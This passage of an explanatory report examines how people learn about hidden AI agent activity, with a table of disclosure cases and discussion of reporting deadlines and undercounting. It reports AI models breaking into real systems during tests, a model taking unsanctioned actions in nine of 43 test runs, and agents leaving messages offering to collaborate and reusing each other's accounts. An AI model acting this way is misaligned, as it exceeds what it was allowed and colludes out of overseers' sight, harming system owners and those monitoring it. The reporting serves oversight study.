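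Operators can also have a duty to tell people afterwards. EU data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report most personal data breaches to the authorities. No comparable deadline appears to have applied to the tip, and Anthropic took three times as long to contact the police after finding it. A deadline wouldn't have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip, which depended on how closely it watched its own tests. AISI found its incident in three days, but by its own account it did so through general security monitoring, not a system built to watch the agents.

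### Cases that leave no report

| Case | Who revealed the hidden fact | Time until affected people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich accounts | The researchers | About five months from the first comments |
| Undeclared visits for Perplexity | Cloudflare, after complaints from customers | Unknown |
| Comet on Amazon | Amazon | The month after launch, according to Amazon |
| Operator of MJ Rathbun | The operator, anonymously | At least six days, and the name is still missing |
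| Fake accounts in AISI's test | AISI | About ten days at most |
| False murder tip | Anthropic | 81 days |

In four of these six cases, the people who ran the AI system revealed the hidden information themselves. In the other two, large technology companies found it with their own tools. No member of the public uncovered it alone, although Demir came closest. Criminals have no reason to disclose what they did, so reports like these probably over-represent researchers and companies that keep good records and are willing to publish embarrassing findings.

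Case reports therefore can't show how often people aren't told. Ten reports would mean ten incidents if every incident were reported, but 10,000 if only one in a thousand were, and nobody knows the actual share. Meta's count of modified smart glasses has the same weakness. The surveys count agents that lack documented disclosure, which is a count of products, not of encounters.

An operator with complete logs can still miss a case, and the people affected have no logs to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three occasions on which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, the company discovered that the search had left out some transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts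 and found no other incidents as severe.

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI counted one such run in 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. The nine runs also weren't independent, since one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

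AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people outside laboratories record what an agent does and check it against what it was supposed to do. A reliable estimate of how common such activity is would require a random sample of messages, calls or accounts, and someone able to trace each one to its source. Operators who hide would be the hardest to trace, so even that estimate would probably be too low.
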